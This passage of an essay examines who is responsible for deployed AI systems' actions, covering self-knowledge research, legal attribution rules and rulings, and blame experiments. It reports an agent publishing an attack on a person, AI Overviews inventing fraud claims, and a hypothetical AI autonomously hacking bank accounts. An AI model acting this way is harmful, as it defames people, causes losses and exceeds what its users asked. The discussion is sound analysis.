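Her answers after deployment are harder to interpret, because by then she knows what the system did. Suppose an auditor shows her the rule that refuses gift claims and mistakenly tells her that she approved it in January. She may reply that it was a sensible precaution against fraud, even if she had never heard of it. Similarly, when she says "I would have approved that", she could be making up a judgment on the spot, as the participants made up reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

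People who say "I never wanted that" may also be mistaken about their past views. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions, and many changed their minds as a result. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion as the one they had always held. After the widow complains to a newspaper, a manager who was content with the savings from wrong refusals could likewise come to believe that she had always opposed those refusals.

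An invented answer can later become true. Taya and colleagues note that when people defend an option they had rejected, they often like it better right afterwards. The manager may likewise come to favour the gift rule for the reasons she gives when explaining why it makes sense. She would then endorse the rule, but she did not endorse it when the system refused the widow's claim, and her explanation is not evidence that she did.

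How much we can learn from the manager's answer depends on how often she would have given it regardless of what she valued before deployment. Suppose half of the decisions an auditor shows her fit those earlier values. She approves 90% of those decisions and talks herself into approving 50% of the others. Her approval then raises the chance that a decision fits her earlier values only from 50% to about 64%. If she approved both groups equally often, the chance would stay at 50%.

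The auditor can measure this by including some decisions the system never made, such as real refusals presented as payments. If the manager defends these as readily as the genuine ones, the auditor should give little weight to her approval. It would be even better to ask her, before she knows how the system performs, to write down what it is for and which mistakes would make her withdraw it. The free-fix test works better if the auditor offers the fix instead of asking whether she would want it. A manager who says she would welcome fewer wrong refusals may be mistaken about herself, but if she declines a free correction, that shows something about her priorities.

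Careful questioning may help as well. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces. For some choices, a trained interviewer helped participants recall how they had decided before showing them the photograph. Participants detected about 80% of the swaps after an interview, compared with about a third without one. "Why did you buy it?" is therefore a poor question to ask months later, but a patient interview on the day of the purchase could be informative.

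### Doris's argument for scepticism

If people know so little about why they act, the problem may extend far beyond deployers. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, Doris begins with a view he calls reflectivism. According to this view, people exercise agency by consciously reflecting on what to do, and they must understand their own desires and beliefs accurately when they reflect. He finds reflectivism throughout the philosophical tradition, and some readings of Frankfurt and Bratman come close to it.

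Doris's main example is voting. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper can gain several percentage points, though hardly anyone would defend a vote by citing the order of the names. He calls a cause of this kind a defeater, meaning a cause of someone's behaviour that they would not accept as a reason for it if they knew about it. His argument goes roughly as follows:

- D1. People exercise morally responsible agency only when accurate reflection guides what they do.
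- D2. When a defeater causes an action, accurate reflection does not guide it.
- D3. We are justified in attributing agency to someone only if we can confidently rule out defeaters.
- D4. Defeaters are a real possibility for any action, and people usually fail to notice them.

It follows that we are never justified in attributing agency to anyone. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that nobody is ever a responsible agent, and it does not depend on how common defeaters are, which Doris thinks nobody knows. "Confidently" in D3 has a moral meaning. We should be sure enough that, if evidence of a defeater came to light later, we still would not have wronged the person by blaming them.

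Giving in to temptation is not usually a problem of this kind. Doris eats doughnuts against his better judgement, but he eats them because they taste good, and he accepts that as a reason. Similarly, a manager who deploys a system without review because she fears missing a target acts against her judgement, but for a reason she understands. A manager who chose the system because the salesman showed it last would have much more trouble recognising the decision as her own.

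Some of the evidence behind D4 is shaky. In a blog post, *Talking to Our Selves*, Doris describes an office where people paid nearly three times as much into an honesty box for coffee when the picture above it showed eyes instead of flowers. He admitted to a reader that researchers had assumed, but not shown, that people were unaware of the influence. Two meta-analyses published in 2017 found that pictures of eyes do not make people more generous overall. Doris says his argument does not depend on any single experiment, since many others support the same conclusion.

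### Partial influences and ordinary confidence

The most direct objection is that a person still makes their own decision when something has a small influence on it. In the review essay *Self-Knowledge and Its Limits*, Schwenkler considers a study of women who moved to one of four American states and whose first names resembled the name of one of the four, as Florence resembles Florida and Louise resembles Louisiana. Of 33,412 women, 12,991 moved to the state that resembled their own name, compared with 10,999 expected by chance. The name therefore made a difference in about 6% of cases. The other 94% chose their state for reasons unrelated to their name, and even the 6% may have had good reasons that the name only reinforced.

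Doris replies that small effects can matter. The correlation between taking aspirin regularly and avoiding a heart attack is only 0.02, yet doctors recommend aspirin to some patients because it saves lives. Several small influences could also add up. Doris adds that because we cannot tell which of the women belong to the 6%, it is hard to rule out a defeater in any particular case.

Schwenkler compares Doris's argument to arguing that because our eyes sometimes deceive us, they might always do so. Psychologists have found many small influences on decisions, but not that these commonly combine to overwhelm a person's reasoning. Vargas (2018), in *Reflectivism, Skepticism, and Values*, points out that the argument also works in reverse. If good reasons sometimes influence people, there may be many more such influences, and these may add up too. To tell which kind usually prevails, we would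 need to know frequencies, which Doris has tried to avoid relying on.

We can also often recognise when irrelevant influences are likely to matter. People choose carelessly when little is at stake, when they act from habit or when they are under stress. A manager who spends six weeks comparing two suppliers' systems has more reason to concentrate than a shopper comparing stockings for an interviewer. If one system makes far fewer errors, the order in which she saw them probably didn't decide her choice. Doris would answer that people are bad at judging how much control they have. That is a reason for the manager to check her reasoning with someone else, but not for the rest of us to suspend judgement about every decision she makes.

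Vargas also questions D1. A reflectivist could treat accurate self-knowledge as an ideal that people approach to varying degrees. He compares it to the ideal of loving every aspect of someone's character, which perhaps no couple achieves, though plenty of people love each other. On this view, a manager who roughly knows why she bought the system is responsible for buying it, and she would be more fully responsible if she understood her motives perfectly.

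These objections make Doris's sceptical conclusion hard to accept, but D3 contains the useful point that how confident we need to be depends on what we intend to do to the person. The widow needs very little confidence about the manager's motives to ask why the system refused her claim. A court that might imprison the manager for fraud needs much more, and should not rely on the manager's own account of what she would have approved.

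### Agency without accurate self-knowledge

Doris rejects both D1 and the sceptical conclusion. He proposes that people exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values. He defines a value as a desire that reliably motivates someone, that they accept as a guide in planning, and that they would be willing to use to defend their plans. People can have a value without knowing it. Someone who makes a hurtful remark may sincerely think he is being honest when he wants to be cruel. We would still hold him responsible, because the remark expresses something that matters to him.

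Other people help to sustain this kind of agency. When someone asks us to explain ourselves, we usually give reasons that make our conduct seem sensible, whether or not those reasons are accurate. Doris calls these rationalisations, without meaning to criticise them. They commit us to behaving in ways that fit what we have said, and others can accept or challenge them. A woman who says she keeps her promises may keep more of them as a result, even if the description was too flattering at first. Doris even says that self-ignorance can be useful. In one study, married people put their chance of divorce at 10% on average, far below the usual estimates. Such optimism might encourage a couple to work at their marriage.

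Conversation also helps others work out what someone values. We may learn little from one decision, since it could have had an arbitrary cause. A pattern across many decisions, together with what the person says about them, is unlikely to be coincidence. On this account, we should judge the refund manager by her record. If she repeatedly rejects corrections that would cost the retailer money and accepts every change that reduces payments, she probably values the savings more than fairness to customers, whatever she tells the auditor.

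The account fits the retailer better than it fits MJ Rathbun's operator. The retailer receives complaints, answers them and can change its system, so others can infer what it values from this record, if a company can have values at all. The operator's few terse messages show fairly clearly an indifference to the agent's conduct, but little else.

Vargas doubts that rationalisations express values. They may be acceptable stories that people tell to deflect attention in a particular situation. A company's statement that it "takes fairness seriously" is an obvious example. Doris could answer that he looks for a pattern in both words and deeds, but then most of the evidence comes from the deeds. Vargas adds that if conversation with others creates a person's values, we need to know why those values belong to that person and not to the others.

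Doris's test for agency may also be too easy to pass. Suppose someone pays for coffee only when there are eyes above the honesty box. We could treat the eyes as an irrelevant influence, or infer from the pattern that she values looking good in front of others. We face the same choice with a manager who always buys the last system she sees. If any regular influence on someone's behaviour can count as one of their values, very few defeaters will be left. Doris requires that the person be willing to use the value as a justification. This would exclude the order of the sales presentations, but it is less clear whether it would exclude a concern for reputation.

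In a commentary published with Doris's summary, Bree Beal and Philippe Rochat ask why people who negotiate their identities in different settings do not end up with several identities. A manager might defend the refund system to shareholders as a way to cut payments, and to customers as a way to pay them faster. Both statements commit her to something, and Doris does not explain which one expresses her values if her conduct fits both. Sofia Bonicalzi and Mattia Gallotti, in a more sympathetic commentary, point out that reasoning with others may bring people no closer to the true causes of their behaviour than thinking alone does. A retailer's directors may therefore all agree on why they bought the system and still be mistaken.

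### The parity argument

These findings suggest a defence of the view that deployers are responsible for everything their systems do. People do not endorse each of their own actions either. A shop assistant may speak rudely to customers out of habit, without ever asking himself whether he approves of the habit or of any particular remark. He is still responsible for being rude. So, the argument goes, the retailer cannot escape responsibility for the widow's refusal by showing that it never endorsed it.

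Some people conclude from this that responsibility does not require endorsement of each act. That is sound if we are right to hold the assistant responsible, and Doris thinks we are, since people can be kind or callous without conscious supervision. But it shows only that the retailer's lack of endorsement does not excuse it. The customers in the queue did not endorse refusing the widow's claim either, and nobody thinks they are responsible for it. To show that the retailer is responsible, we need some further connection between it and the refusal, such as its authority over the system, its power to correct the system or its duty to guard against such errors.

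A sceptic could conclude from the same facts that human responsibility is also in doubt. This assumes, contrary to the previous argument, that people are responsible only for what they endorse, or for what accurate reflection guides. If they seldom meet that condition, they are seldom responsible. The two conclusions are inconsistent because they rest on opposite assumptions about what responsibility requires. It seems more certain that the rude assistant owes his customers an apology than that any particular theory of agency is true, which is a reason to give up the requirement. The sceptical conclusion would also be of limited use to a deployer, since the retailer would still owe the widow the price of her heater even if neither its system nor its rudest employee were responsible.

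The parity argument could also apply to the systems themselves. If people can be agents without knowing why they act, a system's lack of accurate self-knowledge does not by itself show that it is not an agent. This seems right, but it removes only one of several objections to calling the system an agent. On Doris's account, the system would also need values that guide its plans, and it would have to make sense to admire it or be angry with it. Honeybees perceive things, communicate and pursue goals, but he thinks it would be silly to be angry at a bee for stinging. Anger at a system that only sorts refund claims would make even less sense.

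MJ Rathbun is a harder case because it produced justifications for its conduct and argued with people who criticised it. Vargas's worry about rationalisations applies more strongly here, since a language model trained on human writing can produce an acceptable story about almost anything. Evidence of values would have to come from a stable pattern over time. The agent ran too briefly to provide much of that evidence, and neither its underlying model nor its personality file was fixed.

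### Habits and deployed systems

The comparison with the shop assistant also assumes that a deployed system is to its deployer roughly what a habit is to a person, but the two have different origins. The assistant's rudeness developed through his own conduct, in response to what he cared about and what other people tolerated, so it can express his values even if he has never thought about it. System A's rule about gifts came from a vendor, and the retailer may have had no influence on it. A policy can become more like a habit if the retailer spends years reviewing its errors and adjusting it. By then, the errors the retailer has chosen not to correct will reveal a good deal about its priorities.

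The assistant is also present when he acts on his habit. He can hear his tone, see the customer's face and stop mid-sentence. The refund manager is usually not there when her system refuses a claim, and nothing in the moment prompts her to reconsider. This makes it less plausible to treat each refusal as her own remark to the widow.

Other differences make the retailer's position worse than the assistant's. People drift into most of their habits, but the retailer chose its system and could have asked for a trial first. It can also test the system on past claims, which no one can do with a person's manners. It can send all refusals to a clerk from tomorrow, while a habit may take months to break. Because the system deals with far more customers than one rude assistant could, the same fault does more harm and the retailer has more reason to look for it. The assistant may not know how he sounds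 to customers, but the retailer can keep and read a record of every refusal.

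## How the law attributes a system's actions

If the widow sues the retailer over her heater, she has to show that the terms of sale entitled her to a refund and that the retailer did not pay it. She does not have to prove what its manager valued, noticed or would have approved. The system's refusal counts as the retailer's because of attribution, a legal rule that treats an action as a given person's. Most such rules depend on who used the system and what they used it for, and the user's attitude to each later action rarely matters.

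### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it. The Model Law covers computer systems that can form or perform contracts without human review, including systems that behave unpredictably.

Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on a procedure for attributing a system's actions. If they have not agreed on one, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

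UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the law that the user is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not be aware of the system's individual operations, and a court need not determine what the user was thinking. Earlier UN texts were based on the assumption that businesses ran their own software, while this one is based on the assumption that they will use systems that other companies design and operate. The retailer therefore cannot disown a refusal on the ground that a vendor wrote the rule about gifts, although it may have a claim against the vendor.

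The guide treats automated systems as tools without a will of their own, so their actions are always attributed to a person. Attribution does not settle what that person owes, because the last clause of article 7 preserves any other rule on "the legal consequences of attributing an action" to someone. A court that attributes the refusal to the retailer must still apply contract law to decide whether refusing was a breach. Under article 10, using an automated system does not by itself excuse a failure to comply with the law, unless another law provides otherwise.

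The Model Law thus separates the two halves of premise 4. An action can be the deployer's own even if the deployer did not endorse it, and whether the deployer is responsible for its effects is a further question.

### When the outcome was unexpected

Article 8 is an optional exception for states that want one. By default, a business that uses an automated system bears the risk of what it produces. The exception can be illustrated with the £500 promise that the refund system made although the retailer had set a limit of £200. Suppose the customer had claimed for a £40 kettle. Unless the two sides have agreed otherwise, a court would proceed in three steps:

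1. It attributes the promise to the retailer under article 7. The exception applies only to actions that already belong to someone.
2. It asks whether the retailer could reasonably have expected the promise at the time the system made it. What the retailer actually expected is irrelevant. The court may consider the type of transaction, the customs of the trade and what the vendor disclosed about the system, though technical information that the retailer could not readily understand may count for little.
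3. It asks whether the customer knew, or should have known, that the retailer did not expect the promise. Somebody offered £500 for a £40 kettle probably should have known. Somebody offered £45 would have had no reason to suspect anything.

If the retailer could not have expected the promise, and the customer knew or should have known that the retailer did not expect it, she cannot rely on the promise and so cannot enforce it. If either condition is not met, article 8 does not help the retailer, though it could still turn to other rules, such as the law of mistake.

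The exception therefore stops customers from exploiting an obvious malfunction. A retailer cannot use it against the widow, because she is relying on the terms of sale, not on anything unexpected the system did. The exception also depends on what the retailer could reasonably have expected, not on what it approved of, so a retailer that foresaw absurd promises could not use article 8 even if it strongly disapproved of them.

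It is unclear how specific the expectation has to be. Almost anyone who deploys a language model can expect it to say something absurd eventually, but few could have predicted this particular promise. The guide mentions outcomes so unwelcome that the party, had it known about them from the start, would have refused the contract or agreed only on fundamentally different terms. That describes how serious the surprise must be, but not how precisely the deployer had to foresee it. The same difficulty arose in tracing a harm to an earlier choice.

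### Authority and ratification

Courts have much more experience with people who act for others than with automated systems. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, distinguishes several ways in which an agent can bind a principal, the person for whom the agent acts.

An agent has actual authority to take an action when the principal's words or conduct lead her to reasonably believe that the principal wants her to take it. If a retailer tells a clerk to pay refunds of up to £200, the clerk has actual authority to pay a refund of £150. This is roughly what Hobbes meant by acting within one's commission.

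Apparent authority depends on what outsiders reasonably believe because of the principal's words or conduct. If the retailer puts the clerk behind a desk marked "Refunds" and never tells customers about the limit, a customer she promises £300 may be able to hold the retailer to it. The retailer would then be bound by a promise it had forbidden and did not endorse, because it created the impression on which the customer relied.

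If the clerk had neither kind of authority, the retailer can still ratify her promise afterwards, which has the same effect as authorising it in advance. The retailer can do this expressly or through its conduct, for example by knowingly keeping the benefits of a deal. It must accept or reject the transaction as a whole. Ratification normally requires knowledge of the material facts, so the retailer is not bound if it didn't realise that it lacked them. If it knew that it lacked them and went ahead anyway, it may have taken the risk of whatever those facts turned out to be.

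Ratification is the closest legal counterpart of endorsing a particular act, because the principal responds to what the agent did. The manager who reads the widow's file and lets the refusal stand is in much the same position as a principal who ratifies, but a manager who has never heard of the widow is not, even if she is pleased with the year's savings. Ratification requires only assent, however, so a principal may ratify a bad bargain to keep an important customer while regretting every part of it. Similarly, a manager who signs off 10,000 decisions knowing that she has not read them might be bound by all of them even though she endorsed very few.

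The doctrine of ratification, which lets a principal approve an agent's act afterward, exists because people appoint agents without approving of everything they will do. If deploying a system meant endorsing everything it later did, the deployer would have nothing left to ratify.

These rules apply to software only by analogy. The *Restatement* says that computer programs are instruments of the people who use them and cannot be agents. If a program malfunctions unexpectedly, its user faces the same consequences as the user of any other faulty instrument. This can leave a deployer worse off than an employer, because an employer can sometimes argue that a clerk exceeded her authority, and that argument is hard to make about an instrument.

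Even if ratification applies by analogy, MJ Rathbun's operator probably did not ratify the article attacking Shambaugh. Ratification requires the agent to have acted, or claimed to act, on the principal's behalf, and the article did not identify any principal. Telling MJ Rathbun to "act more professional" was not assent either. Leaving it running shows a lack of concern about what it might do next, but does not clearly adopt what it had already published.

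### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Contract law sometimes depends on a state of mind. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cut its trading program off from outside market prices. Few orders remained on the exchange, and Quoine's software began closing customers' positions by buying ether at whatever price was available. B2C2, a trading firm, had set its program to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each whenever there were too few orders to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

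In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued that its customers' trades with B2C2 were void because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades while they were happening, so four of the five judges of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program, and at anything he learned between then and the trades. They asked whether he knew that people would accept the 10-bitcoin offer only by mistake, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. He had chosen the price to protect B2C2 when market data was missing, so the majority upheld the contracts. They also thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the trades.

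Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought the law of mistake had to adapt to trading that no human is watching, and he would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and B2C2 should not have kept the windfall.

The majority's approach looks a little like premise 3, since it carries a state of mind forward from an early choice to the program's later actions. But that state of mind is the programmer's knowledge, and knowing that a program may do something is different from favouring it. The judges needed his state of mind only to decide whether the contracts were void, and nobody disputed that the trades were B2C2's.

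The approach works best when someone has considered the relevant rule. The programmer had chosen the 10 bitcoin price himself, and the trial judge stressed that the programs did only what people had programmed them to do, comparing them to a kitchen blender. A learned policy may set a price that no one ever considered. A court following the majority would then have little to examine, although Mance's question could still be answered. UNCITRAL also discussed looking for a user's state of mind in a system's design and the circumstances of its launch, but left the matter to judges.

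### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

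The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

Air Canada did not endorse the answer, which contradicted its own policy. Attributing the answer to the airline was not enough for Moffatt to win, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal also had to find that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An airline that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence, even though the wrong answer would still have been its own. The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but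 the tribunal followed the same order as the Model Law. It first decided whose statement it was, and then whether that party was liable for it.

### Google's AI Overviews

A German court has considered more closely what makes a machine's statement somebody's own. Google's search engine displays AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model, alongside the usual links. In January 2026, searches for a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam" produced overviews that began with "Yes", followed by claims that the publisher engaged in dubious practices and had ties to companies with which it had no connection. Google's autocomplete suggested this combination of search terms. The article the overviews cited first did not mention the publisher, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The publisher and its subsidiary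 complained on 2 February, but a similar overview appeared eight days later.

On 28 May, the regional court, LG München I (2026), granted an interim injunction that prohibits Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reported the injunction on 9 June.

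Under German law, a court can order someone to stop infringing another's rights even if they were not at fault. Search engine operators normally count as indirect contributors to what their engines display, and have to act only when someone tells them about an obvious violation. They become directly responsible if they have made the content their own. This depends on whether a reasonable average user would think the operator had taken responsibility for the content, not on whether the operator actually endorsed it.

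The judges gave several reasons for attributing the overviews' statements to Google. The overviews summarised and organised the search results in their own way, and they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google had influence over its algorithms. If Google had been required to act only on obvious violations, the publishers would often have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims. Attributing the statements to Google closed this legal version of the responsibility gap.

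The court also accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression. It gave this freedom little weight against the publishers' rights, partly because the opinion in the overview was "the result of an algorithm" rather than a conviction that anyone had formed. The court thus treated the statement as Google's own although nobody at Google believed it, which makes the case a clear example of attribution without endorsement.

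The judgment is limited to ordering Google to stop and does not award damages. The judges also left open whether an operator has to check an overview before anyone complains, since the publishers had complained. Google both built and deployed its system, so the point about choosing to offer the system to the public would apply to a retailer that had bought one, but the point about controlling the algorithms would not.

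A regional court in Berlin took a different view four days later. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the court rejected trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI summaries, because users understand them as summaries of other people's websites and the operator only provides the technical framework. The two courts heard different claims, but both relied on how users understand a summary, and neither based its decision on whether Google agreed with the summary. The Berlin reasoning is more persuasive for a faithful summary than for one that invents an accusation.

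Given the Berlin decision, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) goes too far in concluding that a company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "now owns what that system says". Vetrugno sees the German rulings as converging, but one of the others cited in the paper, from Frankfurt, accepted liability only in principle. PPC Land notes that the court dismissed the claim because the summary was not false.

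Google announced an appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). That appeal cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, because the Munich injunction is interim and German procedure does not allow a further appeal to that court in interim proceedings. A case from Hamm may therefore be more important. An appeals court there held a company to a similar duty under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

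### The position in late 2026

Since January 2026, a California statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault, so the statute doesn't make deployers liable for everything their systems do. The retailer could not tell a California court that the system acted by itself, but it could argue that no reasonable test would have revealed a one-in-10,000 accusation of fraud. It would have much more trouble making that argument about gift claims.

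In Britain, regulators have concentrated on supervision. The regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications form the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which published *The Future of Agentic AI* in March 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) points out that one of the report's examples, a retailer's AI assistant, could concern all four regulators at once. The competition regulator also issued guidance for businesses that month. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* reports that the regulator expects people to review an agent's performance regularly, including how it handles refunds and complaints, and businesses to correct it promptly when it breaks the rules. Following this guidance would soon have revealed the problem with gift claims, and a retailer that ignored it could not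 make up for that by sincerely disapproving of the refusals.

American law is less clear about agents that exceed their instructions. Suppose the retailer tells a purchasing agent to buy 10 heaters and it orders 100. Nearly every state has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, the source of the Massachusetts provision on contracts between electronic agents. The act's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose actions are those of the person using it, which suggests that the retailer must pay for all 100.

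The retailer could reply that the federal E-Sign Act of 2000 protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act does not define when an action is attributable. If courts applied agency law to decide this, the retailer could argue that it never authorised the larger order. The comments to the 1999 act also assume that programs stay within their preset programming, but say that courts may have to reconsider if programs begin to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", as AI agents arguably now do.

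The disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems. A supplier that receives an ordinary order from the retailer's account usually has no reason to doubt it. Under agency law, the retailer would probably be bound through apparent authority, as it would be if the law treated the agent as a tool. The two views lead to different results mainly when the supplier knew about the limit or the order was plainly odd. Article 8 covers the same cases, and a state that adopted it would not have to decide whether software can have authority.

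### Whether the law presumes endorsement

A defender of the four-premise argument could claim that these rules support it. On this view, the law holds deployers to their systems' actions because deploying a system means endorsing what it does, and courts don't ask about endorsement because they presume it.

A presumption of endorsement would fit these rules and decisions poorly. Article 7 attributes actions to the user even when the user did not expect them, and those are the actions a user is least likely to have endorsed. The Munich court attributed an opinion to Google while denying that the opinion expressed anyone's conviction. Air Canada had a published policy that contradicted its chatbot, but the tribunal did not treat the policy as relevant to whose statement the chatbot had made. A presumption that no evidence could overturn would have the same effect as a rule that a system's actions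 belong to its user, and the rule is simpler.

There are also good reasons for the rule that apply even if the deployer disapproves of every error its system makes. Customers need to know whom they are dealing with and whether they can rely on what they read. The deployer chose the system, profits from it and can usually test it, restrict it or insure against its mistakes.

None of this refutes premises 2 and 3. We cannot use a rule that ignores endorsement to determine whether a deployer endorsed anything, and legislators may adopt a rule because it is easy to apply. Under the law, the widow can get her money without the inference, and she can also show that the refusal was the retailer's own act. Neither result implies that the refusal expressed the retailer's values or that anyone there deserves resentment.

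A deployer's attitude usually matters again when the law punishes as well as compensates. Suppose managers at two companies deploy the same refund system, one because it is fast and the other because she expects it to cheat customers who won't appeal. The system wrongly refuses the same claims at each company. Both companies have refused their customers and owe them the same refunds. But fraud generally requires dishonesty or an intention to deceive, so only the second manager is likely to be guilty of it. A prosecutor would have to prove why she chose the system.

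## How people assign blame when a task is delegated

The law mostly attributes a system's actions regardless of what anyone behind it wanted. Jurors, journalists and customers can take those intentions into account, and several experiments have measured how people assign blame. People blame someone who gives an AI a harmless goal less than someone who orders it to do harm, so they don't treat delegating a task as endorsing whatever follows. People who delegate seem to take advantage of this.

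### The man who asked for money

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story about Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI decides on its own that the best way is to hack into bank accounts, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and Henry's at 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause of the losses (80 against 42) and better able to foresee them (68 against 38).

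Later studies varied who chose what, with a separate group of roughly 50 to 80 people reading each version:

| What happened | Henry's blame | The AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Henry asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| Henry tells the AI to hack, and it obeys | 87 | 47 |
| Henry mentions his political hopes, and the AI decides to seek money by hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells Henry to make money, and he decides to hack | 94 | 26 |
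| The AI tells Henry to hack, and he obeys | 87 | 57 |

Participants gave Henry a blame rating of 87 when he ordered the hacking, but only 50 when he just named the goal. People therefore don't seem to treat delegating a goal as endorsing the means. Delegation itself doesn't seem to explain the remaining 50, because participants blamed Henry just as much in the version where he had political hopes but asked the AI for nothing. Some of them may have picked a number near the middle because they were unsure.

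The wording of the stories may exaggerate the gap between 87 and 50, because the story in which Henry orders the hacking calls him "a malicious user" and the story in which he only asks for money does not. The ratings measure blame, which people can assign for carelessness as well as for approval.

People judged Henry more harshly than the AI for the same conduct. They gave him 94 and the AI 74 for the decision to hack, and 50 and 26 for the vague request for money. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human who obeys an order shares its aim, because he could have refused, but think an AI merely complies.

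Another study added the company that developed the AI. When Henry had only asked for money and the company had skimped on safety tests, participants rated the company's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and Henry's at 36. Henry's rating was about 13 points lower than without the company, even though in this version he left the AI unattended to shop for groceries. When he ordered the hacking, and the company had released the AI knowing that it could suggest attacks on banks, participants rated his blame at 88, the company's at 78 and the AI's at 49.

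In the last study, the story described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The blame assigned to Henry for asking for money fell to 28, though he had done nothing different.

All these results come from one story about a serious crime, told to people in Britain and the United States. People might blame a retailer more for its refund system's errors than they blamed Henry for the hacking, because refusing a valid claim is much closer to the system's ordinary work than robbing a bank is to most ways of making money. The story also presented it as fact that the AI had decided "autonomously", which philosophers dispute.

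### Fault that an AI cannot bear

An AI cannot pay compensation, so a court has to divide the fault among people and companies. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidental harms: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a dangerous weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company offering the AI, the person using it and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one.

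The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had given identical answers about the manuscript now disagreed:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who moved the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
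| Juror who spread it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror who moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

"Blame leakage" is the study's term for the AI's fault ending up with the victim or the user. How common it is depends on where the fault ought to go. If the company should take on all of it, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). If the fault may be spread in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). Some of this leakage may just be people giving slightly different answers when asked twice.

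Shifting blame to the victim can be expensive for them where courts reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's own fault. Raising the victim's share from 10% to 25% would cost someone with a $100,000 loss another $15,000. Similarly, a juror who first blamed the refund system for refusing the widow's claim might decide that her son should have put her name on the order after learning that the system cannot be at fault.

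Jurors disagreed about how much of the AI's conduct to attribute to its provider. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deleted data and didn't want to blame the company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another thought the AI could delete files only because the company's settings allowed it to. Blaming the AI had little to do with thinking that it has a mind. Blame correlated only weakly with seeing AI systems as capable of planning (0.12) or of feeling (0.11), and neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

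Some jurors then learned of a rule under which a small change in the percentages would decide how much the victim could collect. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold. Jurors gave no explanation for five of those and repeated an earlier explanation for one. For the other four, they gave new arguments that did not mention the rule. One juror raised the company's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly the figure the rule required, by assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe. The case did not mention such a promise. This juror resembles the people who defended a face they had not chosen, though a juror can also sincerely reconsider.

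### Punishing someone who delegates

If people are lenient towards those who delegate, others have a reason to delegate unpleasant decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this in *Shifting the Blame* with groups of four students playing for money. Player A could divide 20 points fairly, with five for everyone, or unfairly, with nine each for A and B and one each for the other two. A could also leave the choice to B. One of the two remaining players could then give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

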